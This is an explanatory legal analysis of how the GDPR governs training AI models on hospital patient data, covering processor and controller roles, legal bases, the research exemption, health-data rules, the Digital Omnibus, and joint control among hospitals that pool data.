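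The CNIL's *Data breach* (2025) describes how Mobius kept a copy of Deezer's data in an environment that also contained other customers' data, and used Deezer's data to improve its own services. The CNIL rejected Mobius's argument that someone had made the copy without management's knowledge. If an employee made the copy, the argument would have been weak anyway, because Article 29 covers everyone who acts under a processor's authority. Mobius deleted the data on 1 October 2023, almost three years after the contract ended and eleven months after the CNIL learned of the breach. Inside Privacy's *French CNIL imposes €1M GDPR fine on Israeli ad tech firm* reports that the CNIL counted the delay against Mobius.

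The €1 million fine was for failing to delete the data, processing them beyond Deezer's instructions and keeping no records of processing. All three breaches fall under the lower of the GDPR's two levels of fine. An authority that treated such a company as a controller processing data without a legal basis could apply the higher level.

The case concerned service improvement in general, and the CNIL did not have to consider whether Mobius had trained a model. This probably limits the case only slightly as a precedent, because the fault was using Deezer's data for a purpose that Deezer had not set, and a supplier that trains its own product on a customer's records does the same.

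A customer may find it hard to notice such use from outside, so Article 28(3)(h) obliges the processor to supply the information needed to prove its compliance and to accept audits, including inspections. The EDPB expects this information to cover the systems in use, the location of the data, the people with access and the sub-processors. The processor may suggest an auditor, but the customer makes the final choice. The parties may agree who pays for audits, but the price must not be so high that it deters the customer from using its right. A hospital worried about training could ask for a list of all copies of its data and the purpose of each.

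### Clauses on "service improvement"

According to the case summary in the EDPB's *Data breach*, no clause in Mobius's contract allowed the use. A supplier might conclude that it only needs to add one. In *Can processors re-use personal data for their own purposes?*, the lawyers Kowalski, Wucher-North and Dimitrov (2022) describe growing pressure from suppliers for the right to use customers' data this way.

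The EDPB explains that acting "on behalf of" a controller means serving someone else's interest. The company therefore remains a processor if hospital A's readmission model starts to miss patients and the hospital orders the company to retrain it on newer records. But if the company uses the records to improve the product it sells to everyone, it is serving its own interest. Even if hospital A signs a clause that describes this product development as an instruction, the purpose is still the company's.

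The clause could still matter as permission for the company to use the data as a controller. But the CNIL's January 2022 guidance on reuse by processors rules out general permission given in advance. The controller must assess each proposed use separately, and it cannot do that from a clause that only mentions improving services.

The UK regulator, the ICO, took a similar view of training in its consultation on generative AI. In its example, a developer fine-tunes its base model for a customer as the customer's processor, and people then type personal data into the fine-tuned version. The developer may not use that data to train its base model further, because that is a different purpose outside the customer's instructions. It may do so only if the customer agrees to transfer the data to it as a separate controller.

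A company that uses a customer's data to improve its own product can become a controller even if the customer also benefits. The CNIL's how-to sheets give the example of a municipality that tests traffic-analysis cameras with a software company and a video device supplier. The contract lets the companies use the footage to improve the image-processing software, which also helps the municipality. The CNIL would treat all three as joint controllers of the training data if they decided on the purpose and essential means together and the companies did not act solely for the municipality. If one company reused the footage for research that only it benefited from, it would be a separate controller.

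### Written permission

The CNIL's 2022 guidance does let the company reuse the records for its own purposes if the hospital permits it. The company first describes the specific use it wants to make of the data. The hospital then checks whether that use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records, and must refuse if it isn't. If the use is compatible, the hospital can still refuse, and any permission must be in writing. The CNIL recommends that the hospital also tell patients about the reuse and any right to object, though the hospital can delegate this to the company if the company has their contact details.

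If the customer gives permission, the company becomes a controller for the new use. It then needs its own legal basis and must limit the data to what it needs, set a deletion date and answer patients' requests. Kowalski and colleagues expect this to disappoint suppliers, who would rather use the data and remain processors.

The CNIL gives the example of a processor that wants to reuse data to improve its cloud services. This could be compatible with the original purpose if the processor applies suitable safeguards, such as anonymising the data where it does not need to identify people. Kowalski and colleagues write that reuse for "commercial gain or marketing activities" is unlikely to be compatible. In the translated passage quoted in *CNIL*, on the legal site datenrecht.ch, the only doubtful purpose is commercial advertising. The difference matters to the software company because a readmission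 tool sold to other hospitals is a commercial product but not an advertisement. The quoted passage is probably closer to what the CNIL wrote, so a commercial motive alone should not rule out permission.

The two accounts also differ on a point that matters for hospitals. According to Kowalski and colleagues, a controller cannot permit reuse of data that it originally processed on the basis of consent or because the law required it to. Hospitals must keep patient files by law, so this would exclude much of the data they hold. datenrecht.ch instead applies consent and legal requirements to the new use, so the controller does not need to do the compatibility test if patients have consented to that use or a law requires it. datenrecht.ch's account fits Article 6(4) of the GDPR better, since that provision also refers to the basis for the new purpose.

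The company could therefore get permission, but obtaining it from many customers is laborious. Each of the forty hospitals would have to make its own assessment, and the sensitivity of health data counts against permission in each one. Some hospitals might refuse, and the company would have to leave out their records. The CNIL's guidance does not bind authorities in other countries, so a company with customers across the EU could also face stricter views elsewhere.

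### Anonymising first

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but a company that anonymises the hospitals' records to train on them is processing personal data when it does so. Article 4(2) lists alteration and erasure as processing operations, and anonymising a patient's record alters it and erases the information that identifies the patient. Anonymising therefore needs a purpose and a controller.

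If the company anonymises the records to obtain material for its own product, the purpose is its own, and Article 28(10) applies before training begins. It needs the controller's permission even though anonymising protects patients. Deletion protects them at least as well, and a processor may not delete a customer's records on its own initiative either, because the controller decides what happens to them. In its cloud example, the CNIL likewise treats anonymising as a safeguard for a reuse that the controller has already approved, not as a substitute for approval.

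The hospital can instead instruct the company, as its processor, to anonymise the patients' records. The hospital would have to decide whether that use of them is justified, much as it would if the company asked for permission. If the result really is anonymous, the GDPR no longer restricts what the company does with it.

That condition is hard to meet with readmission data. The training data has to show which patients came back within 30 days, so somebody must link each discharge to any later admission while the records still identify people. They can then label each discharge yes or no and remove the identifiers and exact dates. The remaining combination of age, diagnoses and earlier admissions could still identify someone, especially at a hospital with only 3,000 records. If the company removes more detail to prevent this, the data may no longer be enough to train a model that predicts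 readmissions well.

### Can an AI supplier be only a processor?

Some lawyers doubt that the processor role suits AI suppliers. In *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?*, Duhs (2026) argues that regulators and courts tend to classify technology companies as controllers in order to protect people. In *Google Spain*, one of her examples, Google argued that it did not control the personal data in its search results because it had no knowledge of that data. The Court of Justice disagreed, relying on a broad definition of "controller" and on how strongly search engines can affect people's privacy. Duhs infers that a court might treat the supplier of any tool that profoundly affects people's rights as a controller.

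The judgment supports her more strongly for some suppliers than for others. Google decided to run a search engine for its own business, and no customer told it which pages to index. When a company trains a model for hospital A, the hospital selects the patients and the data fields. The ICO's doubts about whether AI developers are really processors fit the software company's position more closely. The ICO has these doubts partly because a developer's decisions while building a model can largely determine how the model will later process data.

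A party's role depends on the operation, and the EDPB and IMY assess it on that basis. Even the ICO accepts that a developer may be a joint controller for some parts of a model's use and a processor for others. Under this approach, the software company could have all of the following roles in the same week.

| Operation | Company's role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Storing hospital A's records | Processor | EDPB |
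| Fine-tuning a model for hospital A on its instructions | Processor | IMY |
| Managing user accounts and invoices | Controller | IMY |
| Training its general product with hospital A's specific written permission | Controller | Kowalski and colleagues |
| Training its general product without permission | Controller, and in breach of the GDPR | EDPB |

This answer works well when the operations are easy to separate, as hosting and product training are. It works less well when hospital staff use a finished AI tool, because the hospital decides to use the tool but the company has decided nearly everything else about the same operation, including which data the tool takes in and what it does with them. Duhs adds that holding several roles at once is complicated for a company and can leave patients' rights unprotected. For example, a patient who asks for her record to be erased may get it removed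 from the hosting system while a copy survives in a training file that another team is responsible for.

The two sides reach much the same result for the company's own product. If the company is a processor, it may not train on hospital A's records for its own purposes. If it is a controller, it needs its own legal basis to use the records, and the hospital needs a lawful reason to share them.

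## What a controller must show before giving data to another for training

Suppose the software company asks hospital A for a copy of its 12,000 records to train its own readmission model, which it would sell to other hospitals. The company has chosen the fields, the storage period and the people who will see the data, so it would be an independent controller for the training. Hospital A would be a controller disclosing personal data to it. The GDPR has no licence or standard procedure for such a disclosure. Each party must satisfy all the ordinary rules that apply to its part and, under Article 5(2), be able to prove that it has.

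### A legal basis for each side

Sharing the file and training on it are separate processing operations, so the hospital and the company each need one of the six legal bases in Article 6.

| Legal basis | Hospital A, for disclosing | The company, for training |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Possible if patients can refuse without any effect on their care | Possible if the consent names the company and its purpose |
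| Contract with the patient | No, since treatment does not depend on the disclosure | No, since it has no contract with the patients |
| Legal obligation | Only if a law orders the disclosure | No, since no law orders it to build the product |
| Vital interests | No, since nobody's life depends on the disclosure | No, for the same reason |
| Public task | Only if a law gives the hospital a task that includes it | Only if such a law covers the company |
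| Legitimate interests | Open to a private hospital, closed to a public one performing its tasks | The likeliest basis |

The requirement in the last row can lead to different results for two hospitals with identical records. A private hospital may rely on its own interest in the disclosure or on the software company's, because Article 6(1)(f) also covers the interests of third parties. A public hospital needs a law that gives it a suitable task, and a duty to treat patients does not obviously include supplying a software company with data.

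Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft for public consultation, a controller that first used data on the basis of a public task or legitimate interests can often keep that basis for a later study. It often cannot if the first basis was consent or a legal obligation, because the new use may go beyond what the patient agreed to or the law required. Hospital A's legal duty to keep patient files therefore does not give it a basis for the new use.

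A common failure is for a hospital to "license" its data to a company without recording a legal basis for sharing it. The patients are not parties to that contract, so it cannot authorise anything on their behalf. Even if the company has a valid legal basis for training, it may have received the data unlawfully. Whether the trained model can still be used is a separate question.

### How the EDPB tests legitimate interests

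In Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB applies the three conditions of Article 6(1)(f) to training. The controller must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

An interest counts as legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated by the controller, and real and present, not speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users and a system to detect fraud. Commercial interests can also qualify, as the Court of Justice accepted in principle in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis federation that had sold its members' data to sponsors. "Selling hospitals a tool that flags patients at risk of readmission" would probably qualify, while "improving our products" is probably too vague to show which data the company needs.

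To show necessity, the company must show that training on this data would serve the interest and that a less intrusive method would not serve it as well. The amount of data matters, and using personal data is not necessary if a model built without it would do the job. In the tennis case, the Court pointed out that the federation could have asked its members first, and the company would face a similar objection. It would also struggle to explain why it needs a copy of the records if it could get an equally good model by training inside hospital A's systems.

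The third condition weighs the interest in sharing the data against the patients' interests. For the patients, the EDPB considers their interest in keeping control of their data, the sensitivity of the data, the scale of the processing and possible later consequences, such as a model revealing training data or being used against them. Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. They may be less likely to expect this use when they have no relationship with the developer, and a line in a privacy policy does not by itself create an expectation. Hospital A's patients told doctors about their illnesses to get treatment, and few of them would know the company's name.

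The company can shift the balance with measures that go beyond its existing duties. It gets no credit for security or notices that the GDPR requires anyway. The EDPB suggests, among other things:

- replacing or masking identifiers before training;
- leaving a reasonable time between collecting the data and using it, so that people can act;
- offering an unconditional opt-out from the start, which goes further than the right to object;
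- erasing data on request even where none of the GDPR's grounds for erasure applies;
- publishing more about the training than the law demands.

An opt-out need not remove much training data. If 3% of hospital A's patients opted out, the company would lose 360 of the 12,000 records and, at one readmission in ten, about 36 of 1,200 readmissions. The loss would matter more if the patients who opt out differ from those who stay, for instance if patients with psychiatric diagnoses opt out more often.

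The opinion contains no thresholds, so two authorities could weigh the same project differently. It also leaves out purpose compatibility, impact assessments and the rules on sensitive data, so a company that passes this test has a legal basis for training but hasn't shown that it meets those other requirements.

### Whether training fits the purpose of collection

Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller may not use personal data in a way incompatible with the purpose it collected them for. Hospital A collected its records to treat patients, so disclosing them for a commercial product is further processing. Patients can consent to the new purpose, or a suitably limited EU or national law can provide for it. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires the hospital to weigh five factors to decide whether the new purpose is compatible.

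The link between the purposes favours the company most. A tool that predicts readmissions serves patient care in a broad sense, and it is closer to treatment than advertising would be. The context of collection weighs against the company, because patients spoke to their doctors in confidence. The nature of the data also weighs against it, because Article 6(4) expressly mentions special categories of personal data, which include health data. The consequences for patients depend on who buys the tool. Patients benefit if a ward uses the score to arrange follow-up calls for those at high risk, but not if an insurer uses it to price their policies. The last factor is safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

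On these facts, the disclosure probably fails. Two of the five factors count against it, and the company cannot change either. A third depends on future customers. The hospital would need strong safeguards to make up for these weaknesses. The disclosure fails more clearly if the hospital made no assessment, or if it assessed "AI development" in general and let the company decide what to build.

In December 2025, the Swedish authority IMY considered training in a case about custody files. The training also appeared incompatible with the original purpose there, and an opt-out could have changed the result. Article 6(4) helps explain why, because an opt-out is a safeguard and also changes the context. A patient who has received a clear explanation and had time to refuse is less likely to be surprised by the use. An opt-out that patients learn about only after training has neither effect. A patient's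 failure to opt out is also not consent, which under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act.

### When model training counts as research

The hospital can skip the compatibility test if the new purpose is scientific research and it adopts the safeguards in Article 89(1), because Article 5(1)(b) then presumes that the research is compatible with the data's original purpose. In its draft, the EDPB applies this presumption to disclosures as well, so if controller A gives data to controller B for B's own research, neither has to carry out the test. The software company can therefore rely on the research presumption only if its training is scientific research.

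The GDPR's preamble gives "scientific research" a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB limits it to genuinely scientific activities and lists six factors for identifying them. A project that meets all six is presumed to be research. Otherwise, the controller must justify calling it research, and its case is stronger the more factors the project meets. The right-hand column is an inference about how the factors apply to the company's plan.

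| Factor | What the EDPB looks for | The company's product project |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A systematic approach, for example a research plan with a hypothesis or, at an early stage, a stated objective | Probably met, since engineers test models against held-back records |
| Ethics | Compliance with the field's ethical standards | Met only if the company follows them, for instance by seeking ethical review |
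| Verifiability and transparency | Results that others can criticise, normally after peer review, and that the researchers share | Not met if the results stay in the company |
| Autonomy and independence | Qualified researchers who choose their questions and methods and are free to publish | Doubtful if the sales department decides what comes out |
| Objectives | An aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, which may sit beside a commercial one | Doubtful if revenue is the only aim |
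| Contribution | Potential to add to knowledge or to apply it in a new way | Depends on what published readmission models already do |

In one of its examples, the EDPB accepts a generative AI start-up's study of bias in such models as research, even though the start-up may use the results commercially. The start-up works with a university faculty, applies for money from a foundation that demands established methods, submits the project to the university's ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. In another example, a retailer's analysis of customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not qualify, because its own marketing staff do the work, it shares nothing, and its only aim is to sell more.

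The company's plan lies between the two but is currently closer to the retailer's, because product development can follow a rigorous method without being scientific research. The company could change the project without giving up its business by agreeing a protocol with hospital A and a university, obtaining ethical approval and committing to publish how well the model works, including for which patients it fails. The EDPB allows researchers to respect trade secrets when they share results, so the company might be able to keep its code private. If the company can stop the researchers from publishing a finding that the model performs badly, the project probably does not meet the factor on independence.

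A developer could reasonably argue that six factors modelled on academic life are too narrow, since most machine-learning development involves hypotheses, experiments and measurement, and the preamble mentions technological development by name. The draft partly addresses this objection, since a project that misses a factor can still qualify if the controller justifies it. But if systematic testing were enough, the retailer's analysis would come close to being research too, and almost any company could reuse almost any data.

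According to the EDPB, research status also covers preparatory work such as extracting, filtering, labelling and pseudonymising records, if these steps have a clear research objective. Research status does not extend to the product. A controller that holds data for research must apply the compatibility test again before using them for something else. The company could therefore not receive 12,000 records for a joint study and then add them to the training set for version two of its commercial tool.

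A controller may keep data for later research after the original purpose has ended, but it must name at least an area of research, not just "future research" in general. It must also have some reason to expect the later projects and regularly review whether it still needs the data.

The presumption that research is compatible with the original purpose covers only that question, and the EDPB insists that the parties still need a legal basis and, for sensitive data, an exception from the ban on processing them. Research makes legitimate interests easier to establish as a legal basis, because its value to society carries significant weight in the balancing test. This is little help to a public hospital, which cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing its tasks.

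### The ban on using health data

The Article 9 check is the hardest for the company. Article 9(1) prohibits processing health data unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. Legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions, so a company that has followed all of Opinion 28/2024 may still have no right to use the data. The controller sharing the data and the one receiving it each need an exception as well as a legal basis.

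Hospital A relies on Article 9(2)(h) to process data for treating its patients. The provision covers medical diagnosis, care and the management of health services, when the processing is done by or under the responsibility of people bound to professional secrecy. A hospital could argue that building a readmission model for its own wards is part of managing its services. That argument does not easily cover a firm building a product to sell elsewhere, which leaves two other routes.

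A controller that relies on the research exemption in Article 9(2)(j) to share special category data has to identify the specific provision of EU or national law that covers its project. That law must contain suitable safeguards. Citing only "research" and Article 9(2)(j) is a common mistake, because the article doesn't permit the sharing on its own. National research laws differ, and Article 9(4) lets member states add conditions for health, genetic and biometric data. A project that is lawful in one country may therefore need a permit or an ethics decision in another, or may not be possible there at all.

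The other route is explicit consent. The EDPB accepts that patients can consent freely unless a physical or mental condition severely affects their capacity. They can agree to an area of research before the exact projects are known (broad consent) or to each project as it becomes known (dynamic consent). With broad consent, the controller must add safeguards to make up for the vaguer purpose. A hospital may not make treatment depend on consent to research that the treatment does not need, so an admission form with a single signature for both would not obtain valid consent to the research.

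Relying on consent would also change which patients are in the data. If 60% of hospital A's patients agreed, the company would have 7,200 records, which may be enough. But the data would leave out patients too ill to consent, who were probably readmitted unusually often, along with many who had died or moved since discharge. A model trained on the remaining records could underestimate the risk for the people it is supposed to identify. Developers who care about accuracy therefore have a good reason to prefer a research law, though consent is an equally reasonable preference for patients who want to decide for themselves.

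### What goes into the file

Even if the parties have passed these checks, Article 5(1)(c) limits the personal data the hospital may send to what the purpose requires. This limit applies to both the hospital sharing the data and the company requesting it. Names, addresses and free-text notes are the obvious things to remove. The EDPB's draft says that researchers should use anonymised data where it can serve the purpose, pseudonymised data where anonymised data can't, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary.

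The number of patients also needs a justification. Suppose the company wants a simple statistical model with 20 facts about each patient. A rough rule of thumb is ten to twenty outcomes per fact, so 400 readmissions would be ample. If one record in ten shows a readmission, that means 4,000 records, a third of what hospital A holds. A neural network would probably need far more. If the company has good evidence that a neural network predicts better, it would have to show that evidence, perhaps by training on increasing portions of the data and recording where the improvement stops. Exporting the full database because that was easier than writing a query fails the check, whatever the model.

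### Telling the patients

Hospital A must tell its patients about the new purpose before it discloses any data. Article 14 applies to the company because it got the data from someone other than the patients. Besides the usual information, the company must tell the patients which legitimate interest it relies on, what categories of data it holds and where they came from. It must do this within a reasonable period, at most one month after it receives the data, or sooner if it contacts the patients or passes the data on before then.

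The hospital must write to people individually even if the company need not, and it has their addresses. It therefore makes sense for the hospital to send a single letter covering both controllers, early enough for an opt-out to have some effect. If a project lasts for years, the EDPB expects the controllers to keep people informed and tell them when the processing changes.

A notice posted on the hospital's website the day after the transfer would fail because it comes too late for anyone to object. A letter that mentions "selected partners" and "innovation" would also fail, because a patient could not tell from it that a company wants to use her discharge letter to train a product.

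### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, and it lists the large-scale use of health data as one such case. Data on twelve thousand patients at one hospital would very probably count as large-scale. Hospital A assesses the disclosure and the company assesses the training. Each must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to address them.

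For this project, the risks would include re-identification of a patient from a rare diagnosis, a breach at the company, a model that reproduces details from its training data, and a sale to a buyer with other plans. If a high risk remains despite the measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority normally has eight weeks to give advice, can extend this by six, and can prohibit the project. The assessment is meant to influence the design, so one dated after the first training run has failed even if its content is good.

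### If the data leave the EU

The last check applies only if the company, or someone it shares the file with, is outside the EU and the few other countries that apply the GDPR. Remote access counts as a transfer, so if the company's Indian subsidiary opens the records on a server in Frankfurt, the company has transferred them to India. Whoever sends the data or gives access is responsible for the transfer, which would be hospital A if it deals with a foreign company directly.

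The simplest case is a transfer to a country whose law the European Commission has formally recognised as adequate. Otherwise the parties usually sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Since the Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, they must also examine whether the destination's laws, for example on government access, would undermine those clauses. Article 49 allows exceptions, such as explicit consent after a warning about the risks, but they are poorly suited to regular transfers. Companies tend to fail here by accident, for example by keeping the file in an EU data centre as promised but not mentioning that a support team abroad can log in to it.

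### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of amendments, would alter two of these checks for AI. Its changes to the AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but its changes to the GDPR are still a proposal.

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus package on 19 November 2025. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new Article 88c would have confirmed that developers and operators of AI can rely on legitimate interests, and a new Article 9(2)(k) would have added an exception to the ban on sensitive data. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council then rejected Article 88c in a compromise text of 15 April 2026. On 22 May, Tar and Newman (2026) reported a later text with wording that AI may rely on legitimate interests. That wording seems to have gone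 into the recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, because Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the article as deleted.

On 21 October 2026 the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating position that restored the article as Article 88 bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it in detail. Under this position, controllers may process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object apply to all such processing, whatever its legal basis. The exception for sensitive data covers only data that remain in a training set incidentally, not data the developer collects on purpose. A developer that finds sensitive data must delete them or, if this is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs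 and away from third parties. The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged and added an article on pseudonymisation.

#### The arguments

Supporters want legal certainty and lower costs. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and a rule in the GDPR itself would settle whether they may. Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne, quoted by White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". In June, when Article 88c was out of the text, Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it could see hardly any real simplification for AI.

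The campaign group noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" and argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would assume that a company's interest in AI prevails over people's rights. The rule would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, as well as chats and posts from decades ago. noyb regards the safeguards as adding nothing because the GDPR already contains them. It also expects American and Chinese companies to benefit most, since few European ones have comparable data or capital.

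Cornelißen and noyb disagree about whether the balancing test survives. Cornelißen writes that it does, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). On the wording he reports, this is the better reading, since a provision that refers to Article 6(1)(f) also brings in its condition that people's rights must not override the interest. noyb's worry still has some substance, because courts tend to assume that a new provision changes the law, and a developer would certainly argue that the legislature has already weighed the interests in favour of AI. noyb overstates its case a little on safeguards. The right to object currently covers only certain legal bases, so extending it to all AI processing would add protection.

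According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EDPS doubted in February 2026 that Article 88 bis was needed. Their doubt is reasonable, because Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis for AI and explains how to test them. The article mostly repeats existing law unless it changes the balance between the controller's interests and people's rights, in which case noyb's view of it is closer to the truth than the Council's.

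Whichever reading prevails, the Omnibus would do little for the software company. Article 9 is the obstacle because hospital A's file consists of health data, and that data was selected deliberately. The Council's exception would help a developer whose web pages happen to include a few posts about illnesses, but the software company would still need explicit consent or a research law.

#### The timetable

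Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. He also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, although noyb lists Germany among the text's supporters. As far as he and Cornelißen report them, Germany's objections were more about trade secrets, cookies and the lack of a prior impact study than about AI training.

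Parliament may take longer. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and the camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. After Parliament votes, Parliament and the Council must agree on a common text with the Commission's help, and every line may change again, including the article numbers. Until then, hospital A and the company have to plan the disclosure under the current GDPR.

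## When organisations that pool data become joint controllers

If hospital A gives records to the software company for the company's own product, one controller is disclosing data to another. If hospitals A, B and C instead pool data into one training set of 20,000 records that serves all three, they will probably make the main decisions about it together. Article 26 of the GDPR would then make them joint controllers, and any patient in the pool could exercise their GDPR rights against any of the three.

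### What counts as deciding together

Each joint controller must take part in determining both the purpose and the means of the processing. The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors describe two ways of doing this. The parties can take a common decision, as three hospitals would if they met and agreed on a project. They can also take separate decisions that converge, meaning the decisions complement each other and the processing could not take place in that form without both.

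The EDPB illustrates converging decisions with a recruitment company that uses its own database of CVs to match job seekers to vacancies. A client adds the CVs it has received directly, and the company searches both sets. The two are joint controllers for finding candidates, even though they never formally made a decision together. The recruitment company is the sole controller for running its database, and the client is the sole controller for the interviews and hiring that follow.

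Joint controllers can have different purposes if those purposes are closely linked or complementary. A shared commercial interest is only an indication of joint control, and a party that gains only a fee is a processor. Organisations that exchange data for unrelated purposes are separate controllers. For example, an employer and the tax authority are separate controllers when the employer sends salary data because the law requires it.

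Sharing infrastructure does not by itself make organisations joint controllers if each could do its part without the others, as when the software company keeps the three hospitals' records on one server but trains a separate model for each hospital.

### Four judgments of the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice developed the idea of converging decisions in cases about social media, preaching and online advertising. It decided the first three cases under the 1995 directive, but the EDPB treats them as valid under the GDPR because the definition of a controller has not changed.

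Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education provider, promoted its courses on a Facebook fan page. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics. According to a case summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein ordered the company to deactivate the page. In June 2018 (case C-210/16), the Court held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook. The company had set parameters such as its target audience, which helped determine how Facebook processed visitors' data. The processing helped the company manage its promotion and Facebook improve its advertising. According to passages quoted by EU Law Analysis (2018), joint controllers do not all need access to the data. The company's responsibility seemed even greater for visitors without a Facebook account, because simply opening the page started the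 processing of their data.

Five weeks later, in case C-25/17, the Court considered the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose members collected personal data while preaching from door to door. The community organised and coordinated the preaching, and it knew in general terms that members processed data to spread its faith. The Court held that the community was a controller jointly with those members, without requiring proof that it had access to the data or had given written instructions about them.

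Fashion ID, an online retailer, embedded Facebook's Like button in its website, and the button sent visitors' personal data to Facebook. In Case C-40/17 (2019), the Court held that the two companies were joint controllers for collecting and transmitting the data, because Fashion ID had made the transmission possible and both companies had an economic interest in it. Fashion ID was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no part in deciding why or how Facebook used it. Organisations that pool data can therefore be joint controllers for some stages of processing and not for others.

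IAB Europe, an online advertising industry association, wrote a framework for recording whether web users consent to the use of their data. The association's members store each user's preferences in a code called the TC String. The Belgian data protection authority fined the association €250,000. According to the law firm Orrick's *CJEU Issues Landmark Adtech Decision on Personal Data and Joint Control* (2024), the association argued that it had no access to the data its members processed. In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (C-604/22, 2024), the CJEU rejected this argument and treated the association as a joint controller with its members.

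As in Fashion ID, joint control did not automatically extend to later processing. LexBlog's *EU Court of Justice confirms earlier case law on broad interpretation* (2024) reports that the association would be a joint controller of that processing only if it also helped determine the purposes and means. According to the law firm Freshfields, the association did not appear to take part in offering advertisements, but the Court left this for the Belgian court to confirm. Belleflamme's *Roles and responsibilities of data controllers and data processors* (2025) reports that a Belgian appeal court upheld the fine in May 2025. The association never handled the data itself, but it was liable for failings that included lacking a legal basis, an impact assessment and sufficient security.

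Belleflamme finds two features in all four cases and in the Lithuanian COVID-19 app case. The processing depended on something the party had contributed, and it served the party's own interests, which did not have to match the other parties' interests. By that reasoning, a hospital association that imposed a binding protocol for training models on its members could become a joint controller, even if it never received any records.

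### The hospitals' pool, stage by stage

Suppose the three hospitals write a protocol together. They decide to pool 20 facts about each adult discharged in the last five years, and they set a date for deleting the pool. The software company stores the records and runs the training on the hospitals' instructions, for a fee. The roles below are inferences from the Court's cases and the EDPB's examples.

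| Stage | Controller | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting records during treatment | Each hospital alone | It does this for patient care, whether or not the project exists |
| Extracting records for the pool | The three jointly | The common protocol determines which records and fields each hospital extracts |
| Merging the records | The three jointly | They decided together to create the pool and what it contains |
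| Training and evaluating the model | The three jointly | They set the common purpose and chose the data for it |
| Using the model on a hospital's own wards | That hospital alone | It decides which patients to score and what to do with the scores |
| Reusing the pool for a hospital's own study | That hospital alone | The others have no part in the new purpose |

Hospital A could most plausibly claim to act alone when it extracts the data, since only its staff open its files. But the EDPB treats extracting data from a medical record for research as separate from keeping that record for care. In its clinical trial example, a healthcare provider and a university that wrote the protocol together may be joint controllers for the trial, while the provider remains the sole controller for care.

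Joint control also does not allow each hospital to use the pool for any purpose it chooses. If hospital B wants to use the 20,000 records to study a drug's side effects, it needs its own legal basis. Every controller that shares data, even with a joint controller, must ensure that nobody uses the data for a purpose incompatible with the one for which it collected them.

If the software company helps choose the fields because it intends to sell the finished model, rather than working only for a fee, it is probably a joint controller with the three hospitals. The EDPB describes a very similar project, in which two app companies and a hospital combine data they already hold to study how changes in blood pressure can help predict disease. One company proposes the essential means, the others accept them after helping to develop some features, and all three can use the results in their own work,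 so they are joint controllers. The proposing company would have been a processor if it had no purpose of its own and the others had only asked it to do the analysis.

Hospital C's role is less clear if it signs the protocol unchanged after A and B have finished it. In its draft guidelines on research, the EDPB writes that agreeing to an existing protocol does not always make a party a joint controller, and that the party may instead be a processor. But hospital C wants the model for its own wards, and it decides whether its 3,000 patients' records go into the pool. Fashion ID was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting data through Facebook's Like button, although it did not design the button. Hospital C is therefore probably a joint controller for extracting and merging its own records. The case is weaker for the training as a whole, because A and B could have trained a model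 on their 17,000 records without C. If C had no use for the model and only collected data as A and B instructed, it would look more like a processor.

### The arrangement between the hospitals

Joint controllers must agree on who does what to comply with the GDPR, especially who informs patients and who answers their requests. Article 26 calls this an "arrangement" and does not specify its form. The EDPB recommends a binding contract, because a controller can then hold another liable for failing to do its share. In case C-683/21, on the Lithuanian app, the Court held that parties can be joint controllers without a formal arrangement. Hospitals that never make one are therefore still joint controllers, and they have also broken Article 26.

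The EDPB expects the hospitals' agreement to cover security, breach notices, the impact assessment, the use of processors, transfers outside the EU and contact with authorities, as well as patients' rights. They can divide the work unequally. For the readmission pool, each hospital could inform its own patients, since it has their addresses. Hospital A already has a contract with the software company, so it could supervise the storage and notify the authority of any breach. If hospital B wants to bring in another processor, it must follow the terms the three have agreed.

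Each hospital must still keep its own records of processing and appoint a data protection officer if the GDPR requires one. Each must also have a legal basis, and the EDPB recommends that joint controllers use the same one for the same purpose where possible. This may be impossible if a private hospital relies on legitimate interests and a public one cannot. If the hospitals share a system, each must also ensure that the data are secure and that nobody uses them for other purposes.

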